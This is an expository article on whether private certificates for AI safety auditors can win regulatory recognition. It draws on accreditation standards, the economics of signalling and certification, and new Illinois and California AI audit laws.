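# Whether private certifications for AI safety auditors can gain regulatory recognition

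## What is certified, who certifies it, and what recognition means

An AI auditor is a person or organisation that checks an AI developer's systems or practices against stated criteria on behalf of others, such as customers, insurers, investors or regulators. Auditing is part of AI assurance, the wider business of measuring and communicating whether AI systems deserve trust. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and estimated that they employ about 12,500 people. Private bodies have begun to offer certificates of competence in AI auditing, which is still a young trade. It is not yet clear whether regulators, legislatures and public buyers will give those certificates any weight.

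A private certificate in AI safety auditing may help its holder win jobs or contracts, but it probably doesn't change her legal position, at least in Britain. AI assurance is not a regulated profession there, so people can offer audits whether or not they have passed an exam. Dentists, by contrast, cannot lawfully treat patients until they are registered. The UK government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated body for AI assurance immediately. Its roadmap also said that the quality of existing AI assurance certificates was hard to ascertain, and that none came from an issuer accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

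### What an auditor does, and why outsiders struggle to judge it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from model evaluation, though people often confuse the two. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit may include evaluations, but it must end in a conclusion that others can rely on.

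Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack. Sending the model a thousand such requests and counting the refusals is an evaluation. An auditor would also want to know whether the company tested the version it released, whether it left out bad results, whether some customers get the model without the safeguard, and whether the company's own policy allowed a release at that score. Someone can be very good at running evaluations and poor at auditing, so a certificate in one is weak evidence of skill in the other. The word "audit" can obscure this difference because, as Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) note in *Going pro?*, people often use it for assurance of every kind.

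Outsiders cannot easily tell a good auditor from a bad one, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers share non-public information with assessors, they do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Even under the system the paper proposes, outsiders might get only a summary or a redacted report. Readers therefore cannot redo the audit, and a clean report looks the same whether the company is sound or the auditor missed a problem. If the worst failures are rare, it will also take a long time to learn from experience which auditors are good.

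So the outsider looks for some sign of the auditor's competence, and a certificate is an obvious one. But the outsider then has to judge the certifier.

### The person, the firm and the AI company

A certificate can attest to an individual's competence. INAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a leaflet from Ireland's accreditation body, gives welders, gas appliance installers and data protection officers as examples. The person described above who passes an exam is in the same category.

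A certification can also attest to the auditing firm's procedures, its impartiality, and how it ensures its staff are competent. In 2025 UKAS was running a pilot to accredit firms that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to run its AI work.

A certificate can also belong to the audited company or its product. A developer may hold one under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The British Standards Institution sells a service that assesses the product more directly, by testing an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets.

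Certifying a person, accrediting a firm and certifying a developer are not interchangeable. A certified person may work for a firm with a financial interest in the client, and an accredited firm may send its weakest team. A developer's certificate is evidence about the developer, and only indirectly about the people who examined it. Public bodies can also use each differently, by admitting a person to a register, designating a firm for a task, or refusing to buy from a developer that lacks a certificate. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government unit CDEI, envisaged certificates for both firms and individuals. The later roadmap added the certification of methods (for example, a quality mark for a particular way of auditing for bias) and judged certifying or registering individuals the most promising option in the near term.

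### Certification and its neighbours

Certification is a body's statement that a person, firm, process or system meets set criteria. Accreditation is a finding, usually by a national accreditation body, that a certifier, tester or auditing firm is competent and impartial. Registration puts a name on an official list, sometimes after a test of competence and sometimes after only a form and a fee. In designation, a public body names a particular organisation as qualified for a task. Licensing is the most restrictive, because the law forbids anyone to do the work without the state's permission.

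Actual usage is looser. The UK government, for example, uses "professional registration" to mean an assessment of someone's skills and experience against professional standards, under a regulated industry authority, which is more than a place on a list. Usage of "third party" is even less consistent. Groves and colleagues reserve the term for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review, and call an auditor with such a contract a second party. ISO (2015), in its international standard for certifiers of management systems, calls those certifiers third parties even though their clients pay them. The same firm can therefore be a third party under one definition but not the other, and a law that requires a "third-party auditor" without defining the term leaves unclear which definition applies.

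### The chain of accreditation

A body that wants to certify people or companies usually applies to a national accreditation body, which assesses it against an international standard. According to European Accreditation, if the decision is favourable, the accreditation covers an agreed scope, and the certifier may use the accreditor's mark for that scope. The certifier then examines the person or audits the company. A buyer should check the accreditation's scope as well as the certifier's name, because accreditation for one kind of certificate does not extend to a new AI certificate from the same body.

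Mutual recognition arrangements link the national accreditation bodies. The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has managed these arrangements since 1 January 2026 and, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, took over the work of two predecessors. UKAS sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The arrangements help a certificate gain acceptance in other markets, but a regulator still has to decide whether to recognise the certificate under its own rules.

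The chain already reaches AI companies. India's accreditor, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) to review certifiers of AI management systems. Such a certifier may not give a client company-specific advice, recommend particular solutions for the client's AI systems, or carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls the audits "inspection" or "assessment".

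For certifiers of persons the governing standard is ISO/IEC 17024. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* dates the current edition to 1 April 2026. The draft of the year before, ISO (2025), shows what the revision asks for, though the final wording may differ:

- The certifier starts from an analysis of the job, identifying its tasks, the competence each task demands, and whether the exam covers that competence.
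- Results must be comparable from one exam to the next, in content and in difficulty.
- Whoever decides on the certificate must have neither trained nor examined the candidate.
- A certifier that also sells training may not make its own course the only way in where an equivalent exists, or suggest that the course makes the certificate easier or cheaper to get.
- Certificates expire. In setting the interval the certifier has to consider, where relevant, changes in technology and the risks from an incompetent holder.

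A certifier of AI auditors is likely to have trouble with the job analysis. The 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed on how to apply each and to what extent. Fifteen interviews are too few to represent a whole field, but if practitioners have not settled what the job is, a certifier could follow every procedure in ISO/IEC 17024 and still test candidates on the wrong things.

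ISO (2026) notes in the introduction to the standard's final text that governments can require certification schemes and that authorities can use the standard when they designate certifiers. ISO also cautions that some posts in public service or government may still need an alternative to certification.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs certifiers of management systems. ISO (2015) acknowledges that the client's payment is a potential threat to impartiality. The standard still allows the payment but requires certifiers to keep some roles separate. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5* (2016), an accreditor's summary, a certifier may not sell management-system consultancy, and if consultancy for a client threatens its impartiality, it must wait at least two years after that work ends before certifying the client. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021) describes the audit. In stage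 1, the auditors review the client's documents and readiness, and in stage 2 they go on site to see whether the system works in practice. People who took no part in the audit then make the certification decision. A surveillance audit follows at least once a calendar year, with recertification in the third year.

Such a certificate gives a regulator only limited assurance. Auditors work from samples, so the result does not guarantee full conformity. IAS also repeats a note in the standard that a certification audit of this kind "is not a legal compliance audit". The audit covers the management system, and a company with an orderly system can still release a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues also think that changes to an AI system can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, while the next surveillance visit may be most of a year away.

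The chain also has gaps. In September 2025, no accredited body issued the British certificates for individuals. The UK government expected general requirements to be hard to write for auditing firms, whose services range from reviewing paperwork to testing models. It saw accredited certification of the firms' management systems as perhaps the most feasible near-term route. Such certification would show that a firm is well run, but would be weaker evidence that it can find a hidden fault in a model.

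### A scale of recognition

Regulatory recognition is any legal or official weight that a public body gives to a private certificate. It comes in degrees, and much of the disagreement about whether a scheme has "gained recognition" arises because people mean different degrees. The examples below are invented, except the one for "Required".

| Step | What the public body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
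| Ignored | Gives the certificate no weight | A ministry hires an AI auditor on price and past work and never asks about certificates |
| Listed for information | Publishes it and draws no conclusion | A public register has a field for certificates, and auditors without any may register on the same terms |
| Some evidence | Counts it together with other proof of competence | A tender gives certified staff five points out of a hundred |
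| Sufficient | Takes it as full proof of competence and keeps other routes open | A regulator admits every holder and sets its own exam for everyone else |
| Required | Makes it a condition of the work, perhaps among other conditions | Firms that assess US defence contractors' cybersecurity must meet ISO/IEC 17020 to gain accreditation |
| Exclusive | Accepts one body's certificate and no other | A statute lets only holders of one named institute's certificate sign audits |

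The defence case, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, comes from ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026). ISO/IEC 17020 is the standard for inspection bodies, and the requirement falls on the assessing firm. Under the same rule, a firm's certificate can be "required" while its employees' certificates are "ignored", so a position on the scale means little unless the reader knows whose certificate it describes.

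A regulator can treat a certificate as sufficient without requiring it, for example by waiving its own exam for holders. Lawyers call this kind of rule deemed status. A regulator can also require a certificate along with other things, such as insurance and proof that the auditor is independent of the client. Whether a required certificate is also exclusive matters mostly to certifiers. They can compete for candidates if the law lets auditors get the required certificate from any accredited body, but if the law names one institute, that institute controls entry to the trade.

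The scale measures only public weight. A certificate that every regulator ignores may still help its holder win work if enough private clients ask for it. CDEI talked to experts in other sectors and found that regulation created the need for certification in aerospace, nuclear safety, food safety and medical devices, while firms elsewhere sought voluntary certificates to stand out from competitors. It also found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. In 2023 CDEI doubted that voluntary schemes for AI were developed enough to communicate trust, because many of the standards they would test against were still drafts.

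## Why a certificate may go unused until a public body accepts it: the economic theory

Economic theory gives possible reasons why some certificates spread only after regulation and others without it. The theory starts with goods whose quality the seller knows but the buyer does not.

### Hidden quality and signals

The standard example is the used-car market in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, all cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. In Akerlof's numerical version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p, only owners of cars of quality below p will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2.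 That car is worth only three-quarters of p to buyers, so they refuse to pay p. No car sells at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

An AI safety auditor who spends three months testing a model has higher costs than one who spends a week reading the company's paperwork. If clients cannot tell the two reports apart, they will pay the same for both, and the careful auditor may have to do less testing or leave the market.

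Akerlof listed several remedies. Sellers can offer guarantees, though an AI auditor could hardly afford to guarantee against the damage a dangerous model might do. Sellers can also build a brand, which lets disappointed buyers punish them by going elsewhere. The state can license the work. Workers can obtain certificates, which for Akerlof ranged from the high school diploma to the Nobel Prize. In discussing schools, he added that the certifier must be credible.

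A certificate can inform employers even if its holder learned nothing useful in earning it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined two groups of workers, with productivities of 1 and 2. Before hiring, employers can see workers' education but not their productivity. An amount of education y costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement would raise the less productive worker's pay by 1 at a cost of y*, so she won't do it if y* is above 1. The more productive worker would get the same raise at a cost of y*/2, so she will do it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups.

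If education were equally hard to get for more and less able workers, both groups would make the same choice, and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart. An exam that any auditor can pass after a weekend of study is therefore a poor signal of skill, however good its syllabus.

In Spence's model, employers may also settle on requiring an education level of 1.9 when 1.1 would identify able workers just as well, and the able workers bear the extra cost. Employers' beliefs sustain themselves, because employers set pay by what they expect of each signal, workers respond to the pay, and the results confirm what employers expected. Spence noted that if some combinations of signals never appear in a market, employers get no data that could correct their beliefs about them. If clients think a certificate in AI auditing is worthless and pay nothing extra for it, good auditors have no reason to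 get one, and the clients never find out whether they were wrong.

### Certification compared with licensing

A state worried about bad auditors could bar anyone who falls below a minimum standard from doing the work. Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) showed that the decline Akerlof described is a general feature of markets with hidden quality, and that a minimum standard raises welfare in some cases. Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, he accepted that certification would probably do better than licensing even where licensing helps. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. Using a different assumption about suppliers' costs, he found that hidden quality does not always make quality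 too low.

Under certification, clients can still hire someone cheaper who has no certificate. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, compared certification with licensing in a market where better-trained professionals do better work. Licensing sets a minimum amount of training, while certification lets clients see how much training each professional has. Both tend to help clients who care a lot about quality and hurt those who don't. Licensing may raise the total gains from trade if clients cannot observe training, but if they can, it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Certification can lead professionals to train far more than the work needs in order to look better than their competitors. In some cases that waste makes certification worse than licensing, or worse than having neither policy.

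Theory therefore does not settle which policy is better. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated that licensing in the United States reduces the surplus an occupation creates for workers and consumers by an average of 12%. Their estimate comes from occupations that some states license and others do not, and the effects looked better where licensing was more common, so it is a weak guide to a trade as new as AI auditing.

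### What a profit-seeking certifier reveals

In Shapiro's model, certification informs clients about training, but a profit-seeking certifier may prefer to reveal less. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns a seller's quality and chooses how much to disclose. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier maximizes its profit by revealing only whether quality passes a minimum, and it can capture a large share of the surplus. The result assumes that the seller knows her own quality and cannot change it, that the certifier has no rivals, and that buyers understand what its mark means.

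A certifier can earn more by issuing a plain pass than by publishing exact grades. Suppose three auditors do work worth $0, $10,000 and $20,000 to a client. If the certifier publishes exact grades, it can charge $10,000 and sell to two of them, or charge $20,000 and sell only to the best. Either way it earns $20,000. If it instead gives a pass to anyone whose work is worth something, clients will pay $15,000, the average for the two who qualify, for an auditor with a pass and nothing for one without. Both auditors will then pay up to $15,000 for the pass, so the certifier can earn $30,000, although clients learn only that the holder's work has some value.

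Auditors can improve, however, which changes the result. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose her quality and finds that a certifier raises it, though to a lower level than if buyers were fully informed. Nor does a pass-only certificate prove that the certifier is seeking profit. *Coarse Grades* points out that the US Department of Energy's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use.

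Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could offer the best auditor an exact grade for a lower fee, and once she left, a plain pass would be worth only $10,000. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, predict that competition among issuers of AI audit credentials will do the opposite, because issuers can win candidates by making training and exams cheaper and faster. They had not measured any decline. The conclusions differ largely because Lizzeri's buyers understand what each certificate reveals, while an AI company comparing several new credentials may not know which exam is harder.

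### Auditors and clients wait for each other

An auditor will pay for a certificate, however good, only if she expects clients to ask for it. Clients, in turn, won't require it until enough auditors hold it, because requiring it sooner would rule out most bidders and might leave them with no auditor. So when a certificate is new, neither auditors nor clients have a reason to act first.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a certificate costs an auditor $6,000 in fees and lost working time. If every client asks for it, she earns an extra $15,000, and if only some do, she earns a proportionate share of that. She breaks even when 40% of clients ask for it (6,000 / 15,000 = 0.4).

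| Share of clients asking | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$6,000 | Does without |
| 20% | $3,000 | −$3,000 | Does without |
| 40% | $6,000 | $0 | Has no reason to prefer either |
| 60% | $9,000 | $3,000 | Gets certified |
| 100% | $15,000 | $9,000 | Gets certified |

Suppose also that clients ask for the certificate only when more than half of auditors hold it. If 20% of clients ask at the start, auditors lose money on certificates and let them lapse. Those clients then find almost no certified auditors to hire and stop asking, until no one asks for the certificate and no one holds it. If 60% ask at the start, auditors get certified, the remaining clients see plenty of certified bidders and begin to ask too, and eventually all clients ask for the certificate and all auditors hold it.

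Zero uptake and 100% uptake are both stable. When nobody uses the certificate, an auditor who gets certified alone loses $6,000, and a client who alone requires it finds no bidders. When everybody uses it, an auditor who drops it saves $6,000 but loses $15,000. The exam is the same in both cases, so low uptake is poor evidence that a certificate is bad.

A push from outside can move the market from the low outcome to the high one. In the market where 20% of clients ask for certification, suppose a new law requires certified auditors for another 25% of audits. The share rises to 45% and the expected gain to $6,750, so auditors begin to sign up. A large buyer that commissions a quarter of all audits could have the same effect through its tenders, and an insurer could through the terms of its policies. Each would only need to keep the share above 40% until other clients start asking too. A grant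 that cut the auditor's cost to $2,000 would instead lower the threshold to about 13%.

The example probably overstates how hard the trap is to escape. When certificates are scarce, the few auditors who hold one may win all the work from clients who ask for it, and gain more than a proportionate share of the $15,000. Auditors also differ, since some have employers who pay the fee and others want the training anyway. A certificate could therefore spread slowly without outside intervention, or level off with only some auditors holding it.

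*How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers and Workers?*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, reports that fewer than 3% of American workers had a voluntary certification, while 29% needed a licence in 2008. The low certification rate fits the idea that certificates go unused without public backing, but does not prove it. The Center attributes the low rate to the dominance of licensing, which leaves fewer occupations where a voluntary certificate could matter.

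### Demand and vouching

Public recognition can help a certificate in two ways that people often confuse. A rule can create demand by making clients ask for the certificate, and a public body can vouch for the certificate by checking it and telling clients that it is credible.

A legislature could create demand for a certificate without vouching for it, by requiring one whose exam no official had read. A regulator could instead study the exam and announce that it tests the right skills, which would vouch for the certificate without requiring anyone to use it. In the example, demand changes the share of clients who ask for the certificate, while vouching changes what it is worth to each of them. If clients trusted it enough to pay holders an extra $30,000 instead of $15,000, the threshold share of clients who ask would fall from 40% to 20%.

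Organizations other than governments can also vouch for a certificate or create demand for it. A national accreditation body can vouch for a certifier's procedures, but its approval doesn't oblige any client to ask for the certificate. A large buyer can create demand but may know nothing about the exam.

Proposals for AI differ in whether they would create demand for auditors, vouch for their competence, or both. Faveri and colleagues want policymakers to set minimum training and credentialing requirements for AI auditors, which would create demand and at least partly vouch for auditors' competence. They also describe a lighter option, in which the law requires companies to complete assessments but leaves the content open. That would create plenty of work for auditors but wouldn't help clients identify the competent ones.

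### The regulatory licence

Demand for a certificate can do harm when the certificate is uninformative. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, proposed the idea of a "regulatory licence" to explain why credit rating agencies prospered while their ratings became less informative. Once a legal rule depends on a private rating, the rater sells compliance with the rule as well as information, and customers will pay for the compliance even if the information is poor.

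Partnoy illustrated the argument with an imaginary company that rates meat. At first shoppers use its ratings only because they are accurate. If the company passes bad meat, shoppers stop trusting it and its income falls. Then the US Department of Agriculture rules that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal, and that only approved raters may grant the seal. The approved raters can now charge more, because sellers have no other way to get the seal. They can also give the seal to meat padded with fat and filler, as long as the department does not withdraw its approval. The company's reputation with the department now matters much more to it than its reputation with shoppers.

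The same reasoning applies to certificates for people. If a statute required AI auditors to hold one of three named certificates, many candidates would choose the easiest, and an issuer could relax its exam at little risk while it stayed on the list. Partnoy judged that American rules of the 1930s, which relied on bond ratings without naming particular agencies, did much less harm than later rules that favoured a few approved agencies. On the scale of recognition above, a required certificate that any competent issuer may offer is safer than an exclusive one.

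Legal compulsion can also make an auditor's refusal more powerful. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the theory of gatekeepers, private parties such as auditors who can block misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Their power is greatest when the client must have their approval. A mandate can therefore increase this power while giving gatekeepers less commercial reason to use it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the public body checks gatekeepers' work and is prepared to strike them off.

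Mistaken recognition may also be hard to undo. In the *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy* (2009), written for a US Securities and Exchange Commission roundtable, Partnoy complained that reliance on credit ratings had spread from regulations into private contracts and investment guidelines. Repealing a rule that requires a certificate would not by itself remove the requirement from contracts that had copied it.

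### When certificates can do without recognition

Companies often advertise certificates that no law requires. One explanation is the unravelling argument, which Asseyer and Weksler trace to papers published between 1978 and 1981. The seller with the highest quality reveals it so that buyers don't assume she is average. The second best then has to reveal hers, and so on down the line, until buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. But buyers will draw that conclusion only if they know the seller could easily have proved her quality. When an exam costs $6,000 and most clients have never heard of it, they can infer very little from an auditor's silence.

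Insurance companies founded Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester, in 1901, and by the early 1920s, Partnoy writes, consumers relied on its labels even though no regulation backed them. Insurers deal with the same hazards repeatedly and pay when something goes wrong, so they had the means and the motive to find out whether the tests worked. Federal workplace safety rules gave the laboratory official status only later.

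That history suggests three conditions under which a certificate can be used without public recognition: buyers return, people can see failures, and the certifier has a reputation to lose. Langenbucher's review supports these conditions by describing when reputation restrains a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper with many clients has more to lose from a scandal than it can gain by being lenient with any one of them. This restraint weakens when outsiders cannot observe the gatekeeper's failures, when one client's fees become too important, or when the gatekeeper expects to leave the business soon.

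Large AI developers may buy audits repeatedly, but they know enough to judge an auditor without a certificate, and some may prefer a lenient auditor. The investors, customers and members of the public who rely on the audit report usually don't choose the auditor. Auditing firms are better placed to use certificates for individual auditors. A firm that hires ten junior auditors a year can watch them work and find out whether the certified ones do better.

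A safety auditor's mistakes are harder to detect than a bias auditor's. A biased hiring tool may leave evidence in thousands of decisions, which someone can compare with the audit. If a safety auditor misses a dangerous capability, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model. In many cases there is also no agreed standard of failure because, as Faveri and colleagues note, it is unclear how good a system must be to pass.

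Certifiers also differ in how much they have to lose if their AI exam proves worthless. In 2024 Faveri and colleagues named two issuers of relevant credentials, the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the International Algorithmic Auditors Association. An association that already serves another profession risks its standing there, so it has more to lose than a newcomer. AI auditing meets the conditions fairly well in hiring, but badly where outsiders rely on a report about a rare danger.

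### What the theory predicts

These arguments imply patterns that laws, markets and the histories of other professions can confirm or contradict:

- Where no public body or large buyer asks for a certificate, it should turn up in job advertisements well before it turns up in audit contracts.
- A credible mandate should cause a jump in the number of holders, perhaps before it takes effect. If the exam stays the same, better information about auditors cannot explain the jump.
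- If recognition merely got clients and auditors past the threshold, people should go on using the certificate after a government withdraws its backing. If they were buying a regulatory licence, demand should collapse unless private contracts have copied the rule.
- Certifiers that a statute names should lose little business after a visible failure until the public body acts against them.
- Where a profession controls an exclusive certificate, entry should become harder and dearer than the work requires. Where several issuers compete and clients cannot compare their exams, the exams should get easier.
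- Private certificates should come into use without the state mainly in trades with repeat buyers and visible failures. A certificate that clients widely demanded in a trade with neither, and with no public backing, would count heavily against the theory.

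## What AI audit laws ask of the auditor

Between July and September 2026, Illinois and California enacted three laws on AI auditors. None requires auditors to hold a private certificate in AI auditing or names such a certificate. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and lets them choose the firm. California will open a public register where auditors must list any relevant certificates they hold, and will designate some auditors as experts in assessing AI risk. The only existing credential to gain much legal recognition is the accountant's licence, which California will accept in place of several of its new rules.

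In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, recommended that government help create auditor certifications and "mechanisms for regulatory recognition" of appropriate ones. *AB 1405* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the registry bill, quoted the recommendation and credited the bill with carrying out a number of the NTIA's ideas. But the bill did less on certificates than the NTIA had recommended, providing only a line for them on a form.

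The table places the new laws on the scale of recognition, next to older ones from New York City and the European Union.

| Law | Who is recognised | By whom | On what proof | From when | Private credential named | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Firm that audits a large frontier developer | The developer that hires it | "Demonstrated competence" | 1 January 2028 | None | Ignored |
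| California AB 1405 | Any registered AI auditor | Government Operations Agency | A completed registration and a fee | 1 January 2029 | None, but auditors list their own | Listed for information |
| California AB 1405, accountants' clauses | Licensed accountants and their firms | California Board of Accountancy | A licence or permit, and compliance with professional standards | 1 January 2029 | Code and standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | Sufficient, for some duties |
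| California SB 813 | Independent verification organisation | Government Operations Agency | Criteria that the agency must write | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None | Undecided |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias auditor of hiring tools | Whoever commissions the audit | Impartiality | July 2023 | None | Ignored |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Firm that audits a very large online platform | The platform that hires it | Proven expertise, objectivity and ethics | 2023 | None, but adherence to codes or standards counts | Some evidence |
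| EU AI Act | Notified body | A national authority | An accreditation certificate or other documents | August 2025 | None, but accreditation counts | Some evidence |

### Illinois: a compulsory audit and a free choice of auditor

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. This made Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of these models to retain an auditor annually if they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

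The auditor checks whether the developer complied with one section of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a frontier AI framework (a set of written protocols for managing catastrophic risk) and to publish a report with each new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon. If a developer promises in its framework to test every model for such help before release, the auditor has to find out whether staff ran the tests and whether the managers responsible had enough authority to act on the results. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat the tests, so the work probably takes at least as much skill in tracing evidence through a company as in testing models.

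The Illinois Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". Its one example is experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Morrison Foerster shortens this to demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, which is stricter than the text. As written, the test applies to the firm, so a consultancy that has employed safety researchers could satisfy the example without putting any of them on the audit. The lead auditor signs the report but needs no personal qualification. Certificates for individuals therefore have no obvious place in the test, though a firm could offer its employees' certificates as evidence of its competence.

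The audit must also be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a settled body of rules for auditing financial statements. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and the Act doesn't say whose standards would count. An accounting firm could argue that its existing methods qualify, but an AI safety specialist would have to rely on best practices, on which practitioners disagree.

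The developer is the first to judge an auditor's competence, because it picks the auditor and no official has to approve the choice. Officials can review the audit only once it is done. The auditor's report must list the people who took part, the method, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. If a developer fails to have a third party perform the audit as the Act requires, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general could presumably argue that an audit by an incompetent firm does not meet the requirement. But the developer would pay the penalty, and $1 million is only 0.2%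 of annual revenue for a company right at the threshold. The Act does not penalize auditors or create a list from which they could be removed.

The Act's independence rules bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor is a third party only in ISO's looser sense. Unlike ISO's standard for certifiers of management systems, the Act sets no waiting period between advising a developer and auditing it. The attorney general or a court would have to decide whether a current consulting contract counts as a "financial interest".

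Illinois has created demand for auditors without endorsing any of them. That demand may also be small, because few companies train models on that scale and earn that much, and each needs one audit a year. The buyers are few and expert, and none has to ask for a certificate, so they are unlikely to raise the use of certificates above the threshold in the earlier example.

Private certification could instead gain recognition in Illinois through federal rules. A developer may comply with the state's law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Morrison Foerster points out that the matching provisions in California and New York have no such condition. If a federal rule required certified auditors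 and Illinois designated it, the certificate would gain legal weight for developers who complied that way, without any change to the state's statute.

Illinois modeled its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and added an audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California and New York laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. Illinois has the same clause on outside assessors alongside its audit rule, but sets no qualifications for them. The law therefore sets a competence requirement for the firm that checks the paperwork on dangerous-capability tests, but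 not for the people who run the tests.

### California's register

California's AB 1405 covers far more auditors and requires less of them on entry. From 1 January 2029, under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. This ban is as strict as a licensing law's, but registering takes only a form and a fee. Applicants do not have to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience, and no official has to judge their skill. A registration number shows that the auditor has given the state certain information.

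That information includes "any relevant certifications or accreditations held by the AI auditor", which the agency must publish with the rest of the entry. The 2025 version of the bill would also have required auditors to name the certifying or accrediting bodies, as the California Senate Committee on Appropriations recorded in *AB 1405* (2025). The final text doesn't require those names. An auditor who took a demanding exam and one who paid for a certificate after an afternoon's course could both enter "certified AI auditor" without naming the issuer, so a client would have to ask who it was.

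The text is also unclear about whose certificates belong on the register. An AI auditor may be a person, a partnership or a corporation. If a firm registers, a literal reading of certificates "held by the AI auditor" covers only the firm's own, such as accreditation as an inspection body. Its employees' exam certificates may not count, though the firm could mention them in the description of its services, which is limited to 500 words. That would give little recognition to a body that certifies individuals, since most people who take its exam are likely to work for firms.

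The final law also reduced other disclosure requirements. The 2025 bill would have required auditors to provide documents substantiating any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. The final law requires a description of the basis for such claims and lets auditors redact trade secrets. Auditors no longer have to state which types of AI system they audit, though they must list the California laws under which they work. Clients will be able to learn a fair amount from the register about what an auditor claims to do, but little about the quality of the work.

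The scope grew even as the disclosure requirements shrank. In 2025, a covered audit was one that a state statute required an independent third party to perform. The final definition covers any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A company that voluntarily hires a consultant to check its controls under SB 53 would now seem to need a registered one. A laboratory that measures whether a model can write malware may fall outside the definition, because it tests the model rather than the company's controls. The register will therefore probably leave out some of the people whose technical competence matters most to safety.

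Once registered, auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist, state the limits of the audit and any material gaps in their access, and keep records for ten years. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The people on an audit must collectively have the knowledge and skill to do it. The Committee on Appropriations' summary of the 2025 bill lists no such competence rule, so the legislature seems to have added one to the standards of conduct even though it left competence out of the test for registration.

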